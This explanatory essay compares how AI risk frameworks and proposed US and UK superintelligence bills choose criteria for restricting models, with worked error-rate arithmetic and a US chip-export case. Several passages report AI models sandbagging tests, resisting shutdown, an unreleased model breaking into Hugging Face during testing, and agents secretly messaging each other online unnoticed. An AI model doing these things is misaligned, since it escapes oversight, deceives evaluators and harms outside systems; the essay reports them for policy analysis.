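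The second criterion is odd because it concerns the state of testing rather than the danger itself. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research list. It explained that outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development because so much of the information is classified, and that anyone trying to build a bomb also faces physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. OpenAI also split an older category, model autonomy. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list but moved a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown to the research list, because it considered its account of that threat too immature.

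This criterion has a reasonable defence, since testers can't apply a threshold that nobody can measure. But it also means a danger can stay off the main list because the science is poor. OpenAI has a more cautious rule for models that sandbag on its tests. If its testers can't overcome the sandbagging, they may use a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do. The company could have treated other hard-to-measure dangers the same way.

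OpenAI's "net new" criterion measures added danger against a fixed 2021 baseline. If OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little danger and none would ever meet the criterion. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival.

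A danger has to meet all five criteria before OpenAI tracks it, but after that a single trait is enough for a model to reach a capability level. Each tracked area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. For example, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone. To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts from automated test scores but makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

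### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped it in 2025 and announced that it would handle persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges of persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It mentioned the definition of severe harm but did not show which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

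Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a wider social and regulatory matter. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the company's own Critical threshold from 2023, which described content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act against their interests. A model that could produce such content could plausibly do severe and lasting damage.

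The dispute is about which kind of persuasion the criteria should apply to. Today's influence campaigns are mostly slow, and people can recover from them, so they probably wouldn't meet the fifth criterion. The model described in OpenAI's old threshold might meet all five. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI judged persuasion by its ordinary, reversible forms and assumed it would stay that way. He makes a related complaint about "unknown unknowns", which the first version treated as a separate threat category. An unidentified danger can't meet the causal-path criterion, so under the 2025 version OpenAI can add it only after someone has worked out how it would cause harm. Any test that requires every criterion to be met has this weakness, since one missing piece of knowledge is enough to keep a danger off the list.

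Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but criticized the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. He was largely right, because under the 2025 version a model that OpenAI fine-tunes or distills from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure clearer than the old one but thought the text committed the company to little because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

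European law has since led OpenAI to list harmful manipulation again, as one of the four risks in its governance framework. OpenAI defines it to include election interference and influence operations, but sets no capability levels for it. The company calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the same framework has three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels.

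The governance framework also has a much lower bar for severity than the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework, which it credits. In February 2025 Meta asked whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's main addition was measurability. Meta then asked whether each model would uniquely enable someone to cause that outcome. That condition is hard to meet, since a model that only matched a rival's existing product might not qualify.

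Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely more on separate capability thresholds for each danger. Google DeepMind calls these "critical capability levels", and one of Anthropic's is for AI-accelerated research. A model that reaches any one threshold triggers the controls for that danger even if it is harmless in every other respect, much as it would under a one-trait rule.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meant for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies build similar products and know much of the same research, so they probably disagree about what a list should include. OpenAI wanted to include only harms that were both on the largest scale and already measurable, while Google DeepMind was willing to include a danger that researchers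 were still in the early stages of learning to measure.

### What happened when a model came close to Critical

In August 2026, after evaluating a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models no higher than High in this area. OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed without waiting for proof, a practice it also describes in its governance framework. This practice reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but produces more false alarms.

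The 2025 text then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra under the company's strictest security rules. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether those new rules count as the missing Critical standard, which the framework leaves OpenAI to decide.

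In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. It announced in August that it would revise the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023. The breach was a separate incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had decided how closely to watch the model by predicting its abilities, and had not been monitoring it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

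The new monitoring depends less on such predictions. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. Since 7 August it has also applied to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI explained in an update on its safety work that by September it had designated Astra as Critical and was preparing to release it. It had still not replaced the five criteria. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, reported that the company was working on a framework for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI wants one before any major run of reinforcement learning continues.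 A safety case has no fixed number of criteria, and someone has to decide whether the whole argument is convincing, so the company is moving further towards overall judgement.

### Who decides, and who can object

| Test | Who decides | What the public learns | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII designation | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk | The developer, by asking for a reassessment after six months or going to the EU courts |
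| Code of Practice characteristics | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | A summary of the developer's framework | Companies that build on the model can complain to the Commission |
| Article 7 additions | European Commission | The legal act and its stated reasons | Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, which they can extend to six |
| Article 5 bans | Parliament and the Council | The legal act and its stated reasons | The EU courts, in limited circumstances |
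| OpenAI's five criteria | The chief executive or a delegate | The new framework, with a list of changes | The board can reverse decisions, and its safety committee can review them |

The Commission must give reasons when it designates a model, as EU law requires for all its binding decisions. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only if it presents new facts that have arisen since the decision. These rules protect companies against mistaken designations. A charity that believes the Commission has missed a dangerous model has no comparable right to demand a designation, although it can try to interest the scientific panel.

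At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on each model and any proposed change to the framework. The group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without its advice. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarize them to protect intellectual property or safety. Its governance framework has a stricter rule for its own revisions, under which OpenAI must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

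Even the staffing of this process is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework internally. The framework gives outsiders no way to appeal, so critics who thought OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion could publish their objections, but OpenAI had no duty to answer them.

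## What happens when any one dangerous trait is enough for a ban?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the US Senate) would write a list of dangerous traits into criminal law and make any one of them enough for a ban. OpenAI, by contrast, can revise its criteria when they no longer fit a model, and misapplying them carries no prison sentence. A British bill with the same aim as the Senate bill defines the AI it would ban by the threat that AI poses to the state.

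### What the American bill forbids

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, AI counts as superintelligent under the bill if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar set a lower bar, which some existing chatbots might have met. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks.

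The bill's pause on advanced development would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

A separate rule covers systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Reason quotes it, and lists six. The first five below come from Reason and from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

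- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions
- probably, the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors named as a banned ability when they announced the bill

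The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including using it inside the company that built it. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. For companies, the sponsors' summary also lists the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

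### Does the list cover today's AI?

Reason argued in November that the bill would outlaw existing AI models if its sponsors are right about what they can do. In the press release that introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list.

The objection holds up well for hacking. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing showed this trait about as plainly as a system can, and the model's unreleased status would not help OpenAI.

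The wording is more ambiguous for AI research. "Automate" could mean automating the whole process, from choosing a question to training the new model, or automating any part of it. On the first reading, a model that only writes code for human researchers is legal. On the second, the bill might even ban the simple programs that researchers have used for many years to try out different training settings overnight. The press release favours the second reading, but a court would start from the words of the act and might give a press release little weight.

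Deceiving humans and modifying one's own functions are even broader traits, at least as Roll Call summarizes them. Any chatbot that can write a convincing letter from a nonexistent bank has some capacity to deceive. An AI agent that writes itself a new software tool is arguably modifying its own functions. The act could exclude such cases, for example by requiring that the model deceive people against its operator's wishes, but a test based only on the capacity to deceive would cover the chatbot.

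The first trait on the list is explicitly a capacity, and a model that refuses requests for hacking help may still be able to provide it. A developer would therefore be taking a risk if it argued that its product doesn't show the trait because it refuses such requests. Users also keep finding ways round these refusals.

The ban on possession extends the problem beyond the large companies to anyone who has downloaded an open model with one of the traits. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a student who had read that a model could hack, and kept it anyway, might be liable. Prosecutors would presumably start with the laboratories.

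### The case for acting before harm

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". That answers a complaint about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not Reason's objection, because a small model with one listed trait would still be illegal.

The sponsors' more direct reply is that they want to restrict systems that exist now. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar described current models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and urged Congress to ban such systems immediately. On this view, Reason has described the bill's purpose, not a drafting mistake. Developers could in principle remove the trait and keep a model in use, but researchers can't yet remove capabilities reliably, so many developers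 would probably have to withdraw their models.

The announcement cites recent incidents as the reason to act early. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In a case that became public in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A law that applies only after harm depends on somebody noticing the harm in time, and if a system overpowered a government, there might be nobody left to enforce the law.

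Sanders and Casar also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards. In the announcement, they accuse all three of taking no meaningful steps to keep these promises. OpenAI's partial halt to training counts against that accusation, though OpenAI chose its length and scope. Casar told reporters that leaving such decisions to the companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

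Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. These are reasons to ban superintelligence, but they support the list of traits only if each trait is a step towards it. That link is much clearer for automated AI research than for deceiving people.

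The sponsors compare their prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison suits a system that could overthrow a government, but not most of the six traits. A bank can use a hacking model to find flaws in its own software, but it has no use for a nuclear weapon. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but withheld his endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach". One such approach would keep the list of traits but change the consequence. Google DeepMind also acts on a single dangerous capability, but it responds with extra security and safeguards, so a mistake does much less harm.

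### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private members' bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, bans an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work. Its definition does not mention human intelligence, so a system that outperformed people in most sciences but posed no threat to the state would be legal under it, though illegal under the American bill. Judging only by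 the two definitions of superintelligence, a narrow hacking system that could cripple the power grid while evading the police might be banned by the UK draft but allowed by the American bill.

The draft deals separately with the resources needed to build such a system. A "precursor resource" must meet three criteria:

- It is "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput".
- It is an essential input to a process that materially contributes to the development of superintelligence.
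- It fits a description that the Home Secretary has specified in regulations.

This is an all-criteria rule. The Home Secretary must specify compute, which here means the capacity of chips designed mainly to speed up AI, not the total number of operations in a training run. Electricity would probably meet the first two criteria, since meters measure it and data centres need it, but the rule would not cover it until the Home Secretary added it. The Home Secretary could not add a better training algorithm, even though it could matter more than thousands of chips, because an algorithm has no quantity or throughput.

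Restricting only what someone can measure would leave a serious gap in a ban, but it matters less here because the consequence is record-keeping. The Home Secretary can designate suppliers of a precursor resource, who must then keep a register of their customers, how much each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a suspicion that a customer is using the resource to commit an offence under the act.

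For capabilities, however, the British draft has its own one-trait rules. It lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve any one of them counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which is a crime. Automated AI research is also a crime. The maximum sentence for an individual is life in prison, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

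### Comparing the two drafts

| Ability | American bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No system may have it | Nobody may work to improve a system's ability to hack independently |
| AI research | No system may be able to automate or greatly accelerate it | Nobody may work towards systems that do much of it with "material autonomy" |
| Weapons | No system may be able to "uplift" their design | Nobody may work to improve a system's ability to design, make or obtain them independently |
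| Deception | No system may have the capacity to deceive humans | Nobody may work to improve a system's ability to talk people into seriously harmful acts independently |

The American bill bans systems for what they can do, while the British draft mostly bans work that improves those abilities. A company in Britain could therefore keep running an existing model, however well it hacks, unless the Home Secretary issued an emergency direction against it. The British rules are also narrower because they count a skill only if the model can use it "independently", meaning without meaningful direction from the people involved. The pump-attacking model from the first section needed an expert to guide it, so improving how well it works under such guidance might be legal. The American traits, as reported, have no such condition.

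The British draft could still stop a lot of ordinary development. A general model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. If its hacking ability improves materially, the draft presumes that the developer's work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The developer is then guilty of recklessness if it ignored that risk, or went ahead, when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Much would depend on whether the developer had followed the precautions the Home Secretary must prescribe, such as filtering the training data.

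The American traits would be the easiest for a prosecutor to prove, since one successful break-in shows that a system can hack. To prove a British skills offence, the prosecutor would have to compare the system before and after the work and show intent or recklessness. The British ban on superintelligence itself would be harder still to enforce, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the armed forces, so a court would have to rely on experts' predictions. The second American definition, the ability to disempower humanity, has the same problem. Prosecutors could use test scores for the first definition, but lawyers would argue over which tasks make up "most".

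Developers could also game the draft's focus on improvement by splitting a large increase into small updates. The draft calls an improvement material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but it sets no baseline date. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each of which raises the share of computers a model can break into by 8%. An expert might not consider any one of them meaningful, but together they raise the share by 47% (1.08<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.47). A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's framework, would make the total increase count.

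### "Could lead to" and "greatly accelerate"

"Could lead to" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Better memory could lead to superintelligence, and so could cheaper chips. If the six traits are the only ones that count, the phrase does little harm, because the list limits what the ban covers. If they are only examples, a prosecutor could try to add almost any useful improvement in AI. ControlAI's wording is tighter. A skill counts as a precursor only if greater proficiency in it "is reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence and the skill also appears in regulations.

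"Greatly accelerate" needs a number and a definition of what is being measured. Suppose that programming takes up 30 of every 100 hours of AI research, and that a model makes programming ten times faster. The same research then takes 73 hours, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. The model has greatly accelerated programming, but perhaps not "the process" of research, which the bill refers to. In another laboratory, where programming takes 80 of the 100 hours, the same model would make research about 3.6 times as fast. The model's legality could therefore depend on who uses it. Reason accepts that people could debate whether even a doubling, the rate that the evaluator METR estimated for progress at Anthropic, counts as "greatly".

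Open wording has some advantages. A developer can stop just short of a fixed compute threshold, but can't be sure where "greatly" begins and may stay further away. Legislators also don't have to predict how the next generation of AI will work. These advantages are weaker in criminal law, where people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits.

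Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. When asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. A bill limited to this trait would end the arguments over deception and hacking, but it would depend almost entirely on what "automate" and "greatly accelerate" mean.

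Under ControlAI's definition, research is automated if the AI shaped its goals or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. This test avoids the word "greatly", and a company's records could show whether it was met. But unlike the draft's rules on skills, the definition does not exclude approval that is merely a formality, so a manager who clicked "approve" at every stage might keep the whole project legal.

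## Does requiring two criteria out of three reduce mistakes?

Rules that use one criterion, like those in the American and British bills, catch most dangerous systems but also many harmless ones. Requiring two criteria out of three can miss fewer dangerous systems and catch fewer harmless ones, but only if the criteria are fairly accurate and don't tend to fail on the same cases. A test that requires every criterion is easier to evade, as the United States found when it tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

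### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the true error rates for AI capabilities. Suppose a regulator uses three yes-or-no criteria to judge 100 capabilities, of which 5 are dangerous and 95 are harmless. A dangerous capability has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, and a harmless one has a 20% chance. For both kinds, meeting or failing one criterion doesn't change the chance of meeting the others.

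If the regulator uses one criterion, it misses 1 of the 5 dangerous capabilities (20%) and restricts 19 of the 95 harmless ones (20%).

Under a two-of-three rule, the regulator catches a dangerous capability that meets all three criteria or exactly two of them. The chance of that is

0.8<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The 3 is there because any one of the three criteria could be the one that fails. The regulator therefore misses 10.4% of the 5 dangerous capabilities, or 0.52 on average. For a harmless capability, the chance of a restriction is

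0.2<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 = 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104

which gives 9.9 false alarms.

A one-trait rule misses a dangerous capability only if the capability meets none of the three criteria, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2<sup>3</sup>). But the rule also restricts 48.8% of harmless capabilities, because only 51.2% of them meet none of the criteria. An all-criteria rule restricts only 0.8% of harmless capabilities but catches just 51.2% of dangerous ones.

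The last three columns of the table show the weighted total of mistakes, with each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 2, 10 or 200.

| Form of test | Misses (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) | Cost if a miss counts 2 | If it counts 10 | If it counts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 1 | 19 | 21 | 29 | 219 |
| Any of three | 0.04 | 46.4 | 46 | 47 | 54 |
| Two of three | 0.52 | 9.9 | 11 | 15 | 114 |
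| All three | 2.44 | 0.8 | 6 | 25 | 489 |

The two-of-three rule makes about half as many mistakes of each kind as the single criterion, because it is wrong only when at least two criteria are wrong about the same capability. It reduces mistakes only if each criterion is right more than half the time. If each one caught only 40% of dangerous capabilities, the rule would catch 35%.

The American bill has six criteria, and OpenAI's framework has five. With six criteria of the same quality, a rule that restricts any capability meeting at least one would restrict about 70 of the 95 harmless capabilities. With five, a rule that requires all of them to be met would miss more than 3 of the 5 dangerous ones.

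### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

A regulator that moves from an all-criteria rule to a two-of-three rule also restricts the capabilities that meet exactly two criteria. In the example, these include on average 1.92 dangerous capabilities and 9.12 harmless ones, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 9.12 ÷ 1.92 = 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving on to a one-trait rule adds the capabilities that meet exactly one criterion, of which 0.48 are dangerous and 36.48 are harmless on average. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 76 times as bad as a false alarm. The two-of-three rule is therefore the best of the four when a miss is between 4.75 and 76 times as bad.

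A miss allows the harm that the restriction would have prevented, so the ratio of that harm to the cost of a false alarm depends on the restriction as well as the danger. Suppose a ban costs a company $100 million if it applies to a harmless product, and prevents $1 billion of harm if it applies to a dangerous one. The ratio is 10, and the two-of-three rule is best. A reporting duty might cost the company only $100,000 and prevent $20 million of harm by giving the authorities some warning. The ratio is then 200, and a one-trait rule is better. A legislature could reasonably use both, with one trait triggering a report and two triggering a ban.

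The range also depends on the share of capabilities that are dangerous. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, the two-of-three rule would be best for ratios between about 25 and 396. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, the range would be 1 to 16. People who agree about how bad a miss would be may therefore prefer different rules if they disagree about how common dangerous capabilities are.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could reply that a miss might destroy humanity's future, which would be far worse than 76 false alarms. If they are right about the harm, the arithmetic supports them. But once a miss is more than 1,216 times as bad as a false alarm, the least harmful policy in the example is to restrict all 100 capabilities, including those that meet no criterion. Most supporters don't want to go that far, and anyone who relies on a very high ratio needs another reason to stop before that point.

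### Criteria that make the same mistakes

If the three criteria always agree, they amount to one criterion. Every rule then catches 80% of dangerous capabilities and restricts 20% of harmless ones, so requiring two criteria has no advantage. If the criteria always agree on half of the capabilities and err independently on the rest, half the advantage remains, with 0.76 misses and 14.4 false alarms.

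The three measures of training size in the EU's Annex XIII have this problem. Criteria can also fail together when they use the same evidence. If all three depend on a model's test scores, a model that deliberately underperforms can avoid meeting any of them. The regulator in the pump example had a better mix of criteria, because how long defenders need to repair their pumps doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

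A useless criterion weakens the rule as much as a redundant one. If two criteria are as accurate as before and the third is no better than a coin toss, the two-of-three rule catches 80% of dangerous capabilities and restricts 20% of harmless ones, the same rates as either accurate criterion alone.

### A criterion that officials can always declare met

Some criteria are so vague that an official can always find a reason to declare them met. The "spirit of sport" criterion on the anti-doping list could be one. If officials always declare such a criterion met, a capability needs to meet only one of the other two, and the two-of-three rule becomes a one-of-two rule. This rule catches 1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 96% of dangerous capabilities but also restricts 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 36% of harmless ones, so false alarms rise from 9.9 to 34.2. Because the law still lists two criteria as required, a company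 that reads it may think it has more protection than it does.

Officials who can declare a criterion met can usually also declare it unmet. If they always declared it unmet, a capability would have to meet both of the other criteria, and the rule would catch 64% of dangerous capabilities and restrict 4% of harmless ones.

The open criterion matters only when the other two disagree. In the example, that happens for 32 of the 100 capabilities, of which 1.6 are dangerous and 30.4 harmless. If officials judged all 32 correctly, the rule would leave only 0.2 misses and 3.8 false alarms, far better than three fixed criteria. An open criterion gives officials the final say on about a third of the cases. That isn't a defect in itself, but the results depend on how well officials judge those cases and whether anyone can correct their mistakes.

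If a rule requires only one criterion to be met, an open criterion lets officials restrict anything. If it requires all of them, officials can't restrict anything on the open criterion alone, but they can exempt whatever they like by finding that the open criterion isn't met.

### When someone can defeat one criterion

The errors so far have been accidental. Now suppose the developers of all five dangerous capabilities deliberately evade the same criterion while keeping the capabilities dangerous. A test based on that criterion alone catches none of them, and neither does a rule requiring all three criteria. The two-of-three rule still catches the 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 64% that meet both remaining criteria. The one-trait rule catches 96%, because it needs only one of them.

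Evaders will target whichever criterion is easiest to defeat, and under an all-criteria rule, defeating that one is enough. Under a two-of-three rule, they may have to defeat the two easiest, and if they can do that, the rule catches none of them. A rule that requires only one criterion would still catch 80% of them. An all-criteria rule is therefore the easiest of the three to evade, and adding criteria to it only gives evaders more to choose from.

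### The American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two criteria:

- Performance: it scored at least 4,800 when one multiplied its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800.
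- Interconnect: it could exchange data with chips other than memory at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on many chips that have to keep exchanging results. But the test covered only chips that met both criteria, so a manufacturer could escape it by lowering either number.

Nvidia did so almost immediately. In early November, it confirmed that it was offering a new chip in China, the A800. The Japan Times (2022) called the A800 the first reported effort by an American company to make an advanced processor for China that complied with the new rules. It exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 it replaced, according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Programmability mattered because the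 rule also covered chips that users could program to reach 600.

Nvidia treated its faster H100 in the same way, producing the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the H800's interconnect speed was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second "for regulatory compliance". DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To cope with the slower connection, its engineers avoided a training method that relies heavily on fast links between chips, and they scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. Each server also had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed.

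Although Nvidia acted openly and legally and gave something up, it still gamed the rule, because the A800 and H800 kept most of what the rule was meant to deny China. When the bureau revised the test a year later, it acknowledged that some chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable" AI training capability, though it didn't name them there.

The revised test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the interconnect criterion. A chip now fell under the strictest controls if it met either of two conditions:

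- a performance score of at least 4,800, or
- a performance score of at least 1,600 together with a "performance density" of at least 5.92, where density is roughly the score per square millimetre of chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the change, describes the density condition as a way to preempt future workarounds. The bureau worried that Chinese buyers would combine a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a chip that scores 5,000 and has a density of 6 with two half-sized chips. Each scores 2,500, well below 4,800, but the density is still 6, so both remain restricted. To avoid the restrictions, the manufacturer has to make a chip that is worse at the calculations.

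Dropping a required criterion usually brings more false alarms, and the bureau took steps to limit them. It exempted chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, including many chips for gaming computers. Manufacturers control their own marketing, so this exemption could lead to a new kind of evasion, but the score cap limits how much they could gain. The bureau applied a milder rule to data-centre chips somewhat below the main thresholds, whose danger is less certain. It asked exporters to notify it before selling these chips to China and gave itself 25 days to object.

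A two-of-three rule might also have caught the A800, if the chip still met the third criterion. The bureau instead removed the criterion that Nvidia had got around. This is simpler, but it loses any help the criterion gave in telling dangerous chips from harmless ones.

Nvidia kept designing chips to fit the rules, and Fortune (2025) called the H20 the company's latest attempt to make one that complied with US law. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it still needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to NVIDIA (2025). By late July, the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow the sales after all.

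In January 2026, the bureau brought back a second criterion, this time for deciding which licence applications get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Exporters who satisfy certain conditions get this review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Requiring both criteria has the opposite effect here, because they are conditions for leniency. As under a one-trait rule, a chip that is too high on either measure still faces the presumption of denial, so a manufacturer gains nothing by lowering only the other.

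The new policy raised the performance threshold to 21,000, more than four times the old one, but kept the licence requirement. A separate requirement from 2023, which covers sales to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, was still fully in force in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Nvidia could fit the A800 so closely to the limits because the government had published exact numbers. Legal scholars call this kind of law a rule and contrast it with a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whose meaning a court works out after the driver has acted. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to settle the details beforehand, while standards usually take more work to use, because people must work out what they mean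 before acting and a court or official must do so again afterwards.

Rules therefore suit questions that come up often. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the 37th case. Exporters have to classify chips all the time, so exact numbers make sense for them. An authority that judges only a few new AI capabilities each year might be better off with a standard, at least until it has seen enough cases to know what a good rule would be.

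Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. The drawback is that they can also use its gaps, as Nvidia did with the A800, which complied exactly with the 2022 rule. Leaving room for later decisions has a drawback too. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the published limits, but a later decision still left it with billions of dollars in losses.

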